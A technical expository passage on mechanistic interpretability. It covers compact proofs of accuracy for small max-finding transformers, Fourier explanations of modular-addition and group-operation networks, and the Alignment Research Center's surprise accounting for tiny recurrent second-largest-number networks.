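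Code tallied the arithmetic operations in each proof, and Gross and colleagues rounded the counts to the nearest power of two. Their figure of 2⁴⁷ for brute force is consistent with the 2⁵⁴ that their appendix gives for lists of five. The second figure is 128 times the first, while the formula predicts a factor of 80, but rounding could account for the difference. However, 2⁴⁷ itself looks too high. The network uses each of its roughly 8,200 main weights about once at each of four positions, with one multiplication and one addition each time. That makes about 2¹⁶ operations per list, or 2⁴⁰ for all the lists. Even at 2⁴⁰, brute force would take about 33,000 times as many operations as the cubic proof.

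In the bottom half of the table, from the sub-cubic proof down, the guarantee falls from 0.702 to 0.283 while the number of operations stays at 2²¹ or 2²². All these proofs still multiply out the copying table, which takes on the order of v²d operations, and Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound it with fewer. They think this is partly because they know that the weights implement copying but don't understand how. The faster treatment of attention would help only in a larger network, and only if someone also found a shortcut for copying.

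### Growth with longer lists

According to the formulas, going from four numbers to five multiplies the length of the brute-force proof by 64 × 5/4 = 80, that of the cubic proof by 25/16, or about 1.6, and that of the sub-cubic proof by about 1.2. Going from four to twenty multiplies the length of the cubic proof by 25 and that of the brute-force proof by about 4 × 10²⁹. Gross and colleagues' results for longer lists roughly follow these formulas.

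| Numbers in the list | Symbols | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic guarantee | Sub-cubic operations | Sub-cubic guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 0.941 | 2²² | 0.705 |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 0.914 | 2²³ | 0.674 |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 0.884 | 2²⁴ | 0.561 |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 0.882 | 2²⁴ | 0.622 |

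For lists of twenty, the cubic proof ran in under two minutes. Brute force at that length would have taken about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, so Gross and colleagues estimated the true accuracy by sampling for lists longer than four.

By the definition in section 1, the cubic proof's growth lies between graceful and explosive, since the number of operations rises with the square of the list's length. The number of unexplained dimensions barely rises with length, from 12,800 for lists of four to 14,848 for lists of twenty, because each extra number adds only two rows of 64 table entries for its position. Both measures grow faster with the number of symbols. Doubling the symbols from 64 to 128 multiplied the cubic proof's operations by eight and its unexplained dimensions by four.

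However, these figures don't hold the standard of fidelity fixed. The share of lists that the cubic proof fails to certify rises from 4.7% at length four to 11.6% at length twenty, where the networks' own errors account for only about 0.5 percentage points. The cubic proof therefore meets a 95% guarantee for lists of four but not for the longer lists. How fast proof length would grow at a constant 95% is unknown, because that would take a better proof for the longer lists. The uncertified share at least grows more slowly than the list, increasing by a factor of 2.5 while the list becomes five times as long. The guarantees from the weakest proofs don't decline steadily as lists get longer. The quadratic-attention proof's guarantee rises from 0.316 to 0.354 and 0.392, then falls to 0.322.

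Proof length also leaves out the work of finding the proof. The obvious way to find the best gap for each case takes longer than brute force, but the finished proof only has to list the gaps and check that they work. Proof length doesn't include the human effort of inspecting the networks and writing the general arguments, which Gross and colleagues could reuse at every length. The proofs treat the computer's arithmetic as exact, and the researchers leave the correction for rounding to later work.

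### Why small errors can empty a guarantee

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as using pessimal ablation, which sets every unexplained part of the network to whatever value would hurt accuracy most. If the network still gets a list right, the unexplained parts cannot change its answer on that list. Mean ablation uses average values instead, which a proof can't rely on. Pessimal ablation is a much stricter test, and an essentially correct explanation can fail it.

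The table of attention scores, for example, is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into one or two simple patterns and a remainder that looks like noise. Multiplying these out gives 35 simple terms, which are quick to compute, and one product of the four remainders. In the network they examined most closely, that last product changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. The scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 7, so the noise is at most about a quarter of that gap and does hardly any harm.

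This is hard to prove with little computation. Multiplying the four remainders together would prove it, but that is the large computation the proof is meant to avoid. The alternatives give much larger bounds.

| How the proof bounds the noise | Bound | In steps of one number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders together | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some together and bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
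| Bound each by its largest singular value | 43 | 6 |
| Carry the worst case through all four in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Bound each by its overall size (Frobenius norm) | 2,732 | about 400 |

The bounds grow because a worst-case calculation doesn't allow for errors cancelling. If 32 errors of size 0.1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.6, but a proof that doesn't use information about the signs has to allow for 3.2. Multiplying four matrices of width 32 involves three rounds of such sums, so the gap between typical and worst case could reach a factor of about 180.

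With a bound of fourteen steps, the proof can't rule out that the network favours a number fourteen below the largest. Only a little over a third of lists of four have no other number that close, so the proof can't certify many more than that. The quadratic-attention proof uses a bound of this kind and guarantees an accuracy of 0.316, which is roughly in line with this limit. Some of the cruder methods, when applied to the direct path, left a guarantee of about three in a million.

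Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up. If they are right, the explanation of how a network works can stay short, but showing that nothing else in the weights interferes takes almost as long as multiplying everything out.

Gross and colleagues also tested whether the remainders behave like noise by replacing their entries with random numbers drawn from the same distribution. With random entries, the largest difference averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real value for that network. So the remainders have some structure, with larger errors for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues think this may come from the training data. When the largest number in a list is high, the second-largest tends to be further below it, so a little noise matters less.

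When the proof strategy stayed the same, more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Networks whose attention scores came closer to a single pattern tended to get tighter bounds, although this explained only about 41% of the variation between networks in the clearest case, and 22% for lists of twenty. The relationship reverses across strategies. The strategies that use the most understanding give the loosest guarantees, because they also compress the most and leave more room for worst-case error. Proof length therefore has to be judged together with the guarantee, and a short proof with a poor guarantee is evidence that the explanation is missing something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and consider compact proofs promising because they account for many of the qualities of a good explanation.

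### Typical cases and larger networks

Gross and colleagues suggest reasoning about the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their study, is more pessimistic about proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees won't work for large networks in the long run, because a proof has to account for every way the parts might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour being explained.

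ARC would instead assume that there is no structure except where someone has pointed it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives one tenth as a best guess. The guess is open to revision if someone finds a pattern. ARC applied the same approach to the maximum-finding networks, with an argument that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms rather than bounding them. The results came much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs did. (ARC's later mechanistic estimates, on other small networks, develop the idea.)

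This seems like a reasonable trade for measuring average accuracy, but it gives up the guarantee. In the network above, someone who assumed random remainders would have underestimated the largest error by nearly 30%. The error is small enough that this does no harm here, but such an estimate is only as reliable as the search for hidden structure behind it. In slides for their 2024 conference paper, Gross and colleagues list two other possible remedies, fine-tuning the network and sampling. They also note that error bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers, a problem that a one-layer network doesn't have.

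Later researchers have tried compact proofs on richer networks, including ones trained on group operations, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks at small language models. It describes the need to write a new proof by hand for each model and task as the main obstacle to scaling, and outlines a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that represents the activations at many layers with one shared set of features.

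The recipe goes through the network one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error from the layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 and every layer added an error of 0.1, the bound would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and about 102 after ten, while the description of the network would have grown only tenfold. Tasks with long chains of steps may need more layers, so the error bound could become too loose to guarantee anything useful well before the explanation became too long to read.

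On TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple English stories, the method gives a vacuous bound for the whole model but a non-vacuous one within a single layer of neurons. A large part of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron at the same time. The simplest form of the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron for each input, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature supplies only about 30% of the total strength of the features acting on the neuron.

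The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on everything except the strongest feature. This raised that feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in activation reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase. In the model's middle layer, a moderately penalised crosscoder kept 63% of its performance when the researchers removed all but the strongest feature at each neuron, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction looked similar across models that differed a thousandfold in size.

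So part of the error seems to depend on how researchers describe the network, and better descriptions could reduce it. Depth remains a problem even without worst-case reasoning. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the full reconstruction recovered above 90% of the model's performance on average in the first layer, but only 13% in the last.

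## Modular addition and group operations

Gross and colleagues' maximum-finding networks have no neurons, so their proofs did not have to deal with a nonlinear layer. Networks that do modular addition have such a layer, and researchers took almost two more years to explain it after working out the rest of the network. Modular addition wraps around at some number n, called the modulus, which sets the difficulty of the task. Hours on a clock wrap around at 12 in the same way. With n = 113, 50 + 80 gives 17.

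### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, and it learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly too. It places the numbers around a circle, so that adding becomes rotating:

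1. The embedding table turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/n, and the whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to n.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), the point reached by rotating through both angles.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for the others.
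4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

With exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough, because only the correct answer scores exactly 1. But at frequency 1, the answers on either side of it score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. Other frequencies have the same problem with different answers. At frequency 14, the answers 8 away from the correct one score 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than the modulus, 113.

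The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and different wrong answers score close to the right one at each. For 50 + 80, the wrong answers 9 and 25 score 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five waves have equal weight, the right answer gets a total of 5, while the best wrong answers, 1 and 33, get about 2.6. The right answer therefore leads by about 2.4, compared with 0.0015 when only one frequency is used.

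Nanda and colleagues found that five waves, with one fitted weight each, account for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse, while deleting everything else cut its loss by 70%. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons each closely follow a formula in a single frequency. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The test didn't replace the other 79 neurons or show how the neurons carry out step 2.

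### Clocks and pizzas

Step 2 requires multiplication, because cos(w(a+b)) contains the product of cos(wa) and cos(wb). Attention can multiply, since each head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight that also depends on the input. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the clock algorithm and tests what happens when attention weights are constant, so attention can't do this multiplication. The networks still learned to add modulo 59, but they used a different method, called the pizza algorithm.

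A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a+b)/2, so the direction of that line gives the sum. The neurons then double the angle. The drawback is that the score for each answer shrinks with the midpoint's distance from the centre:

score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

When the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Several frequencies help here too, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three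 circles. The number of frequencies an explanation needs for a given accuracy therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the modulus.

### Why about log n frequencies are enough

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which rebuilds a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A modulus n has at most log₂ n prime factors, so a few remainders are enough.

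A wave whose frequency shares a factor with n gives the same score to all answers with the same remainder. If n is prime, no frequency shares a factor with it, but each wave still gives nearly the same high score to a group of answers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. The group differs for each frequency but always contains the right answer, so the right answer has the highest total when the scores are added.

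Their theorem concerns m frequencies, chosen at random and given equal weight. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ρ and δ are between 0 and 1. When ρ is one half and δ is about 0.156, the condition reduces to m > ln n. For n = 113 it gives five frequencies, which happens to be the number in Nanda and colleagues' network.

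A wrong answer scores nearly as high as the right one only if almost all the waves happen to be near their peaks at that answer. The chance of this falls exponentially as the number of waves rises, so the number needed to rule out about n wrong answers grows only like log n.

The proof isn't fully rigorous because it replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones. McCracken and colleagues call the result a heuristic. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, gives logarithmic growth without that step, but it requires 14 frequencies at n = 113 and 27 at n = 12,769, compared with 5 and 10 under the heuristic formula. In both cases, squaring the modulus roughly doubles the number of frequencies.

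| | n = 113 | n = 12,769 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the addition table | 12,769 | 163 million |
| Natural logarithm of n | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Frequencies, by the heuristic formula | 5 | 10 |
| Bits needed to list those frequencies | 29 | 126 |
| Neurons, at eight for each unit of n | 904 | 102,152 |

The list of frequencies takes a little over four times as many bits. It has twice as many entries, and each entry takes about 12.6 bits instead of 5.8 because there are now 6,384 possible frequencies instead of 56. This is still graceful growth by the definition in section 1. A network could also solve the task with one frequency at n = 12,769, but the right answer's lead would be about one ten-millionth.

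McCracken and colleagues tested the prediction by training transformers with constant and with ordinary attention on moduli from 7 to 4,013, and networks without attention on moduli from 3 to 4,999. The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. In all three kinds of network, the number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve closely. (The second column of the table goes beyond the tested range.)

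They also checked individual neurons by replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves in a and b. In networks without attention, with one to four layers, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In deeper transformers, the replacement worked only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a+b.

The last row of the table uses the ratio of neurons to modulus that McCracken and colleagues chose for their networks without attention. They don't know how many neurons each frequency requires. If networks keep this ratio, an explanation that gives the frequency and offset of every neuron grows in proportion to n. That is much faster than the list of frequencies, which grows in proportion to log n, but slower than the addition table, which has n² entries.

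The logarithmic rule does not hold for a network that has a single hidden layer and receives each number through its own on/off input, without a trainable embedding table. Such a network learns nearly every available frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained one modulo 23 with 512 neurons, and it used all 11 frequencies. At n = 12,769, 6,384 frequencies would be available. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding table sharply reduces the number of frequencies the network learns, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

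The network that uses every frequency with equal weight has a shorter description than one that uses ten arbitrary frequencies, even though it is hundreds of times more complicated when measured by the number of frequencies.

The list is arbitrary because the task doesn't determine it. He et al. show that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that which one dominates depends on how strong and well aligned each was in the random starting weights. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single dominant frequency isn't guaranteed in general, since training a lone neuron on this task can leave it with a mixture. Wide networks may still settle reliably on one frequency per neuron, but the task and training method alone don't guarantee it.

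### The nonlinear layer as numerical integration

Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. confirmed what the neurons compute by running the layer on every pair of inputs. This treats the layer as a lookup table and doesn't explain how the neurons produce their result. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal et al. (2024) replaced the table with a formula. They studied 151 transformers with constant attention, trained on addition modulo 59 and differing only in random seed and data split.

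Each neuron applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Apart from a common scaling factor, a neuron with frequency k receives cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), where the offset φ differs from neuron to neuron. Its effect on answer c follows cos(wc + ψ), where ψ is almost exactly 2φ. The values of φ are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

Adding up a curve's heights at evenly spaced points approximates the area under it, with each point contributing a rectangle. In these networks, each neuron is one rectangle. The exact area is

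∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score from step 3, up to a constant. With 512 neurons shared among four frequencies, one formula replaces roughly 128 neurons, plus a correction for the gap between the rectangles and the true area.

The formula greatly reduces the computation needed to check the layer. The layer has 512 neurons and the residual stream is 128 numbers wide, so running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes on the order of 228 million operations. Yip and colleagues aimed for a method that goes through the weights once and does a fixed amount of work per pair. This would take on the order of 69,000 operations, about 3,300 times fewer, ignoring constant factors.

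The check that needs less computation gives a much weaker result. In the most closely examined network, the true error of the integral was 3–5% of its typical size, depending on the frequency, but the proven bound was 48–70%. Anything below 100% counts as non-trivial. The bound is loose for much the same reason as in the maximum-finding networks. It assumes that the curve is at its steepest everywhere and that neighbouring errors never cancel. These figures cover only the absolute-value half of ReLU, because the other half is linear and easy to tabulate.

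The explanation also fits some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its inputs and outputs. Those 100 networks contained 358 frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of those frequencies. The offsets passed Yip and colleagues' rough test of even spacing in only 54 of the 100 networks. In their own networks, He and colleagues later found the same doubling and even spacing. They describe the sum over neurons as a majority vote in which the noise cancels.

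### One algorithm or two

Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variance in their networks' output scores and the pizza formula for only 86%, even though the networks have constant attention and so should use the pizza algorithm. The reason is a small second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It strengthens the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, where the pizza algorithm is weak. When they kept only the absolute-value part of ReLU, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance and the clock formula for 85%. An explanation that left out the second wave would describe most of each neuron correctly but get the pattern of output scores wrong.

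In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at how the neurons' inputs vary across all pairs of numbers. For both kinds of network, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, instead of forming a circle. This held even for a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the disc must appear if each neuron applies the same offset to both numbers, and in hundreds of trained networks the offsets nearly matched. They conclude that the clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally.

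When the network received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, instead of a disc. This torus takes four dimensions to describe. The disc is a projection of it, so one family of shapes covers every network in the study.

This makes the general explanation shorter, since one description replaces two. But Zhong and colleagues had measured a difference in the outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the right answer's score doesn't depend on the distance between the two inputs, their constant-attention network was at 0.17 and their ordinary one at 0.85. Anyone predicting the scores, or which answers fail when part of the network is removed, would have to add that difference back to the explanation.

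### From addition to other groups

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 shuffles of five objects also form a group. Doing one shuffle after another gives a shuffle, and the order matters. The table of all pairs has 14,400 entries. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to predict the result of combining two shuffles, and turned two competing explanations of the networks into compact proofs.

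The older explanation, by Stander and colleagues, uses cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. For example, one block contains the 24 shuffles that send the first object to third place. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined shuffle is in its block. Otherwise, the neuron can fire, which raises the scores of answers outside the block. Many neurons with different blocks can together single out one answer.

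Wu and colleagues point out that this explanation leaves a lot unspecified. Many different input weights cancel on the right block, and some of them would also nearly cancel on many other pairs, which would make the network perform badly. The output weights only have to be smaller inside the block than outside, and the explanation doesn't mention the bias, a constant that the network adds to each answer's score. The proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't specify, and its lower bound on accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks.

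Wu and colleagues' own explanation uses representations, which describe each element of a group as a matrix, so that combining elements means multiplying matrices. For shuffles of five objects, the matrices of one representation rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space among themselves. They call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. They found that the networks have neurons for every ordered pair of vectors in the set, so this ρ-set requires at least 25 neurons.

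Changing the inputs rearranges the pairs but doesn't change the sum over all of them. An answer's score therefore depends only on how it differs from the right answer, as cos(w(a+b−c)) does in modular addition. If a network followed the explanation exactly, a single run would determine its accuracy on all 14,400 inputs. The proof runs an idealised network once, then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. It counts an input as correct if the right answer's lead is larger than that bound.

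| Method | Networks with at least 95% guaranteed | Average guarantee | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100 of 100 | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0 of 100 | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets | 45 of 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The ρ-set guarantees were mostly near 100% or exactly 0%, with about half the networks in each group. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks do work differently. In some, a direction that should be the same for every neuron varies, and others lack neurons for some of the pairs. For the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

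A guarantee of 0% doesn't prove that the coset explanation is wrong, since a better proof based on it might give a higher guarantee. But the usual alternative, intervening on the network to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted, was even less informative here. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation can't be true, the results still appeared to support it.

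These results don't include a growth curve like the one for modular addition, but the best case can be estimated mathematically. Going from five objects to six enlarges the table from 14,400 entries to 518,400, while the simplest ρ-set grows from five vectors to six and its circuit from 25 neurons to 36. The proof's running time grows faster than the circuit because it rises with the square of the number of shuffles, a 36-fold increase at a fixed number of neurons. Nobody knows whether the explanation would still fit about half the networks for six objects.

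### How much depends on symmetry

The general formula for modular addition stays short as the task becomes enormously larger, but modular addition is about as favourable as a task can be. Adding one to a always adds one to the answer, so an explanation that works for one pair works for all of them. Without such a rule, the counting argument from section 2 applies. A random table modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits to write down, and one modulo 12,769 takes about 2.2 billion. A network that had learned either table perfectly could not be completely explained in fewer bits by any interpretability method.

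Most tasks probably lie between these extremes. Even with this much symmetry, the short formula describes an idealised network. Trained networks also have extra waves, uneven offsets and missing neurons, which differ from seed to seed. Some of these details follow a pattern, like the second wave at twice the main frequency, and take only one more line to describe. Others seem to need a separate description for each network. Nanda and colleagues warned in 2023 that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work and that larger models would probably need automated methods.

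## Finding the second-largest number with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered has more than 200,000 weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has put substantial effort into a network with 432 and still can't explain most of it. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The difference comes partly from the symmetry of modular addition and partly from ARC's stricter standard for explanations.

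The 432-parameter network belongs to AlgZoo, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that covers four families of tasks. In the family that ARC has studied longest, each network takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest. ARC analysed networks for lists of two, three and ten numbers. This is one of the few cases where the same researchers tried to explain the same task at several levels of difficulty.

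These networks are recurrent, meaning that they read the list one number at a time and update a set of d running values, the hidden state, with the same weights at every step:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ)

scores = C hₙ

xₜ is the number read at step t, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. A has d² entries, b has d, and C has one row of d entries for each of the n positions, so the network has d + d² + nd parameters. The numbers in the lists are independent draws from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so about half are negative.

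| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handmade network | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | fully understood |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less understood |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | not fully understood |

The list and the hidden state get longer together, so these three networks can't show how much of the added difficulty comes from each.

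### Six regions and an error rate of 1 in 13,000

When a list has only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, and a network can find it by subtracting. ARC's handmade network gives the first position a score of x₁ − x₀ and the second a score of x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

The trained network does almost the same thing. ARC first rescaled its neurons so that the entries of b became +1 and −1, which changes none of the network's answers. After the first number, one neuron is on and the other is off, depending on whether the number is positive or negative. After the second number, the first neuron is on, the second is on, or both are. This divides the plane of possible pairs into six wedges that meet at the origin. No neuron switches on or off within a wedge, so the second position's score minus the first's is a simple linear expression there:

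a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive but differ from wedge to wedge. The network is right if this difference is positive whenever x₀ > x₁ and negative whenever x₀ < x₁.

In four of the wedges, only one neuron is on at the end. Each of these wedges lies entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and the network gets every pair in them right. The line runs through the other two wedges, where the network would be right everywhere only if a₀ and a₁ were equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from the true one. The network gives wrong answers in the two thin slivers between the lines, one at each end. Together the slivers cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full 2π, or roughly 1 part in 13,000. Gaussian pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so this fraction is the predicted error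 rate, and it is very close to the rate ARC measured.

ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate, meaning a prediction deduced from the weights without any sample inputs. This one took a handful of arithmetic operations. Reaching the same precision by running the network on random pairs would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

### Counting surprise in bits

One of ARC's two tests of an explanation is surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence the explanation relies on and how much it leaves over:

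total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

The first term counts the checks whose success the explanation does not account for, at one bit per yes-or-no check. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation. The sum resembles the two-part code from section 2, except that reasoning steps that hold for every possible set of weights add no bits, however long they take to write down.

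ARC illustrates the method with a logic circuit that has eight on/off inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noting this takes one bit and reduces the total to about 107. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE. Confirming this takes 23 yes-or-no checks and leaves nothing unexplained, so the total is 23 bits.

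For the 10-parameter network, ARC arrives at a total of about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four entries of A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four easy wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two wedges | 22 |

The four bits in the middle row look redundant. In a wedge where only one neuron is on at the end, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one entry of A, and the first row already includes whether that entry is larger than 1. Removing them would bring the total to about 36 bits and would not change ARC's conclusion.

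ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, which is roughly how far training narrowed down the possible weights. Nobody can measure this number directly, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is 320 for 10 weights at 32 bits each. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible, since training probably had to push the two coefficients close together to make the network this accurate.

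An inelegant explanation can pass. For example, a lookup table is good enough if a network has memorised unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

### Why checking regions stops working

ARC calls its analysis of the 10-parameter network "brute force" because it goes through the regions one by one. This is easy with six regions, but each additional number in the list adds a step, which acts like another layer of the network and can cut every existing region into several pieces.

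In the 10-parameter network, the second step cuts each half of the plane into three. If every later step also cut each region into three, a list of ten numbers would produce 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 regions. Even at one bit of surprise per region, the explanation would be almost three times as large as the 432-parameter network, whose weights hold 13,824 bits. With 16 neurons, the cuts could be much finer. The first step allows two on/off patterns and each of the other nine allows up to 2¹⁶, for a maximum of about 4 × 10⁴³ patterns. The true number is probably far smaller, but ARC expects it to grow exponentially with depth.

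By contrast, each extra number in the list adds only 16 parameters if the network keeps 16 neurons, so a region-by-region explanation soon becomes far longer than the weights it is meant to explain.

ARC had already given up on pure region-checking for the 32-parameter network, and instead looked for approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several similar ones. This reduces both the computation and the surprise, but relying on more of these symmetries can make the result less exact. ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different symmetries and amounts of computation, and both were roughly as efficient as random sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than with the 10-parameter one.

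### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

For lists of ten, ARC stopped working through regions and looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning. It found five, which the list 3, 5, 1 illustrates:

| Neuron | What it approximately holds | Value after 3, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the largest number before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | how much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
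| 7 | the maximum so far, minus the latest number | 4 |
| 6 | the same, but leaving out the second-to-last number | 2 |
| 1 | the same, but leaving out the third-to-last number | 4 |

(All the maxima also include zero, which matters only when the other numbers are negative.)

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is always the maximum so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the value of the previous sum, while neuron 4 subtracts that old maximum from the new number and keeps the result if it is positive. Neurons 6 and 7 then compare the new number with what this pair holds, and neuron 1 combines all four.

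Leave-one-out maxima like those in neurons 6 and 1 are useful for finding the second-largest number. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. In the example, leaving out the 3 makes no difference, but leaving out the 5 reduces the value from 4 to 2. Adding back the latest number, 1, gives 3, the second-largest number in the list.

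ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. The handmade network needs 22 hidden neurons, but the trained network has only 16, so it can't be an exact copy of the design. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. Most of the 11 unexplained neurons have dense connections to the others, unlike the five in the table. The descriptions of those five are also approximate, and the errors become more serious as the neurons get more complicated.

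ARC therefore has a good idea of how the network could solve the task and a fair account of about a third of its neurons, but can't use these to estimate the network's accuracy. It expects doing so will require combining the two approaches, features and symmetries, in a mostly automatic way.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC's other test weighs how close an estimate is to the network's true accuracy against how much computation it uses. The baseline is random sampling, which runs the network on many random lists and counts the correct answers.

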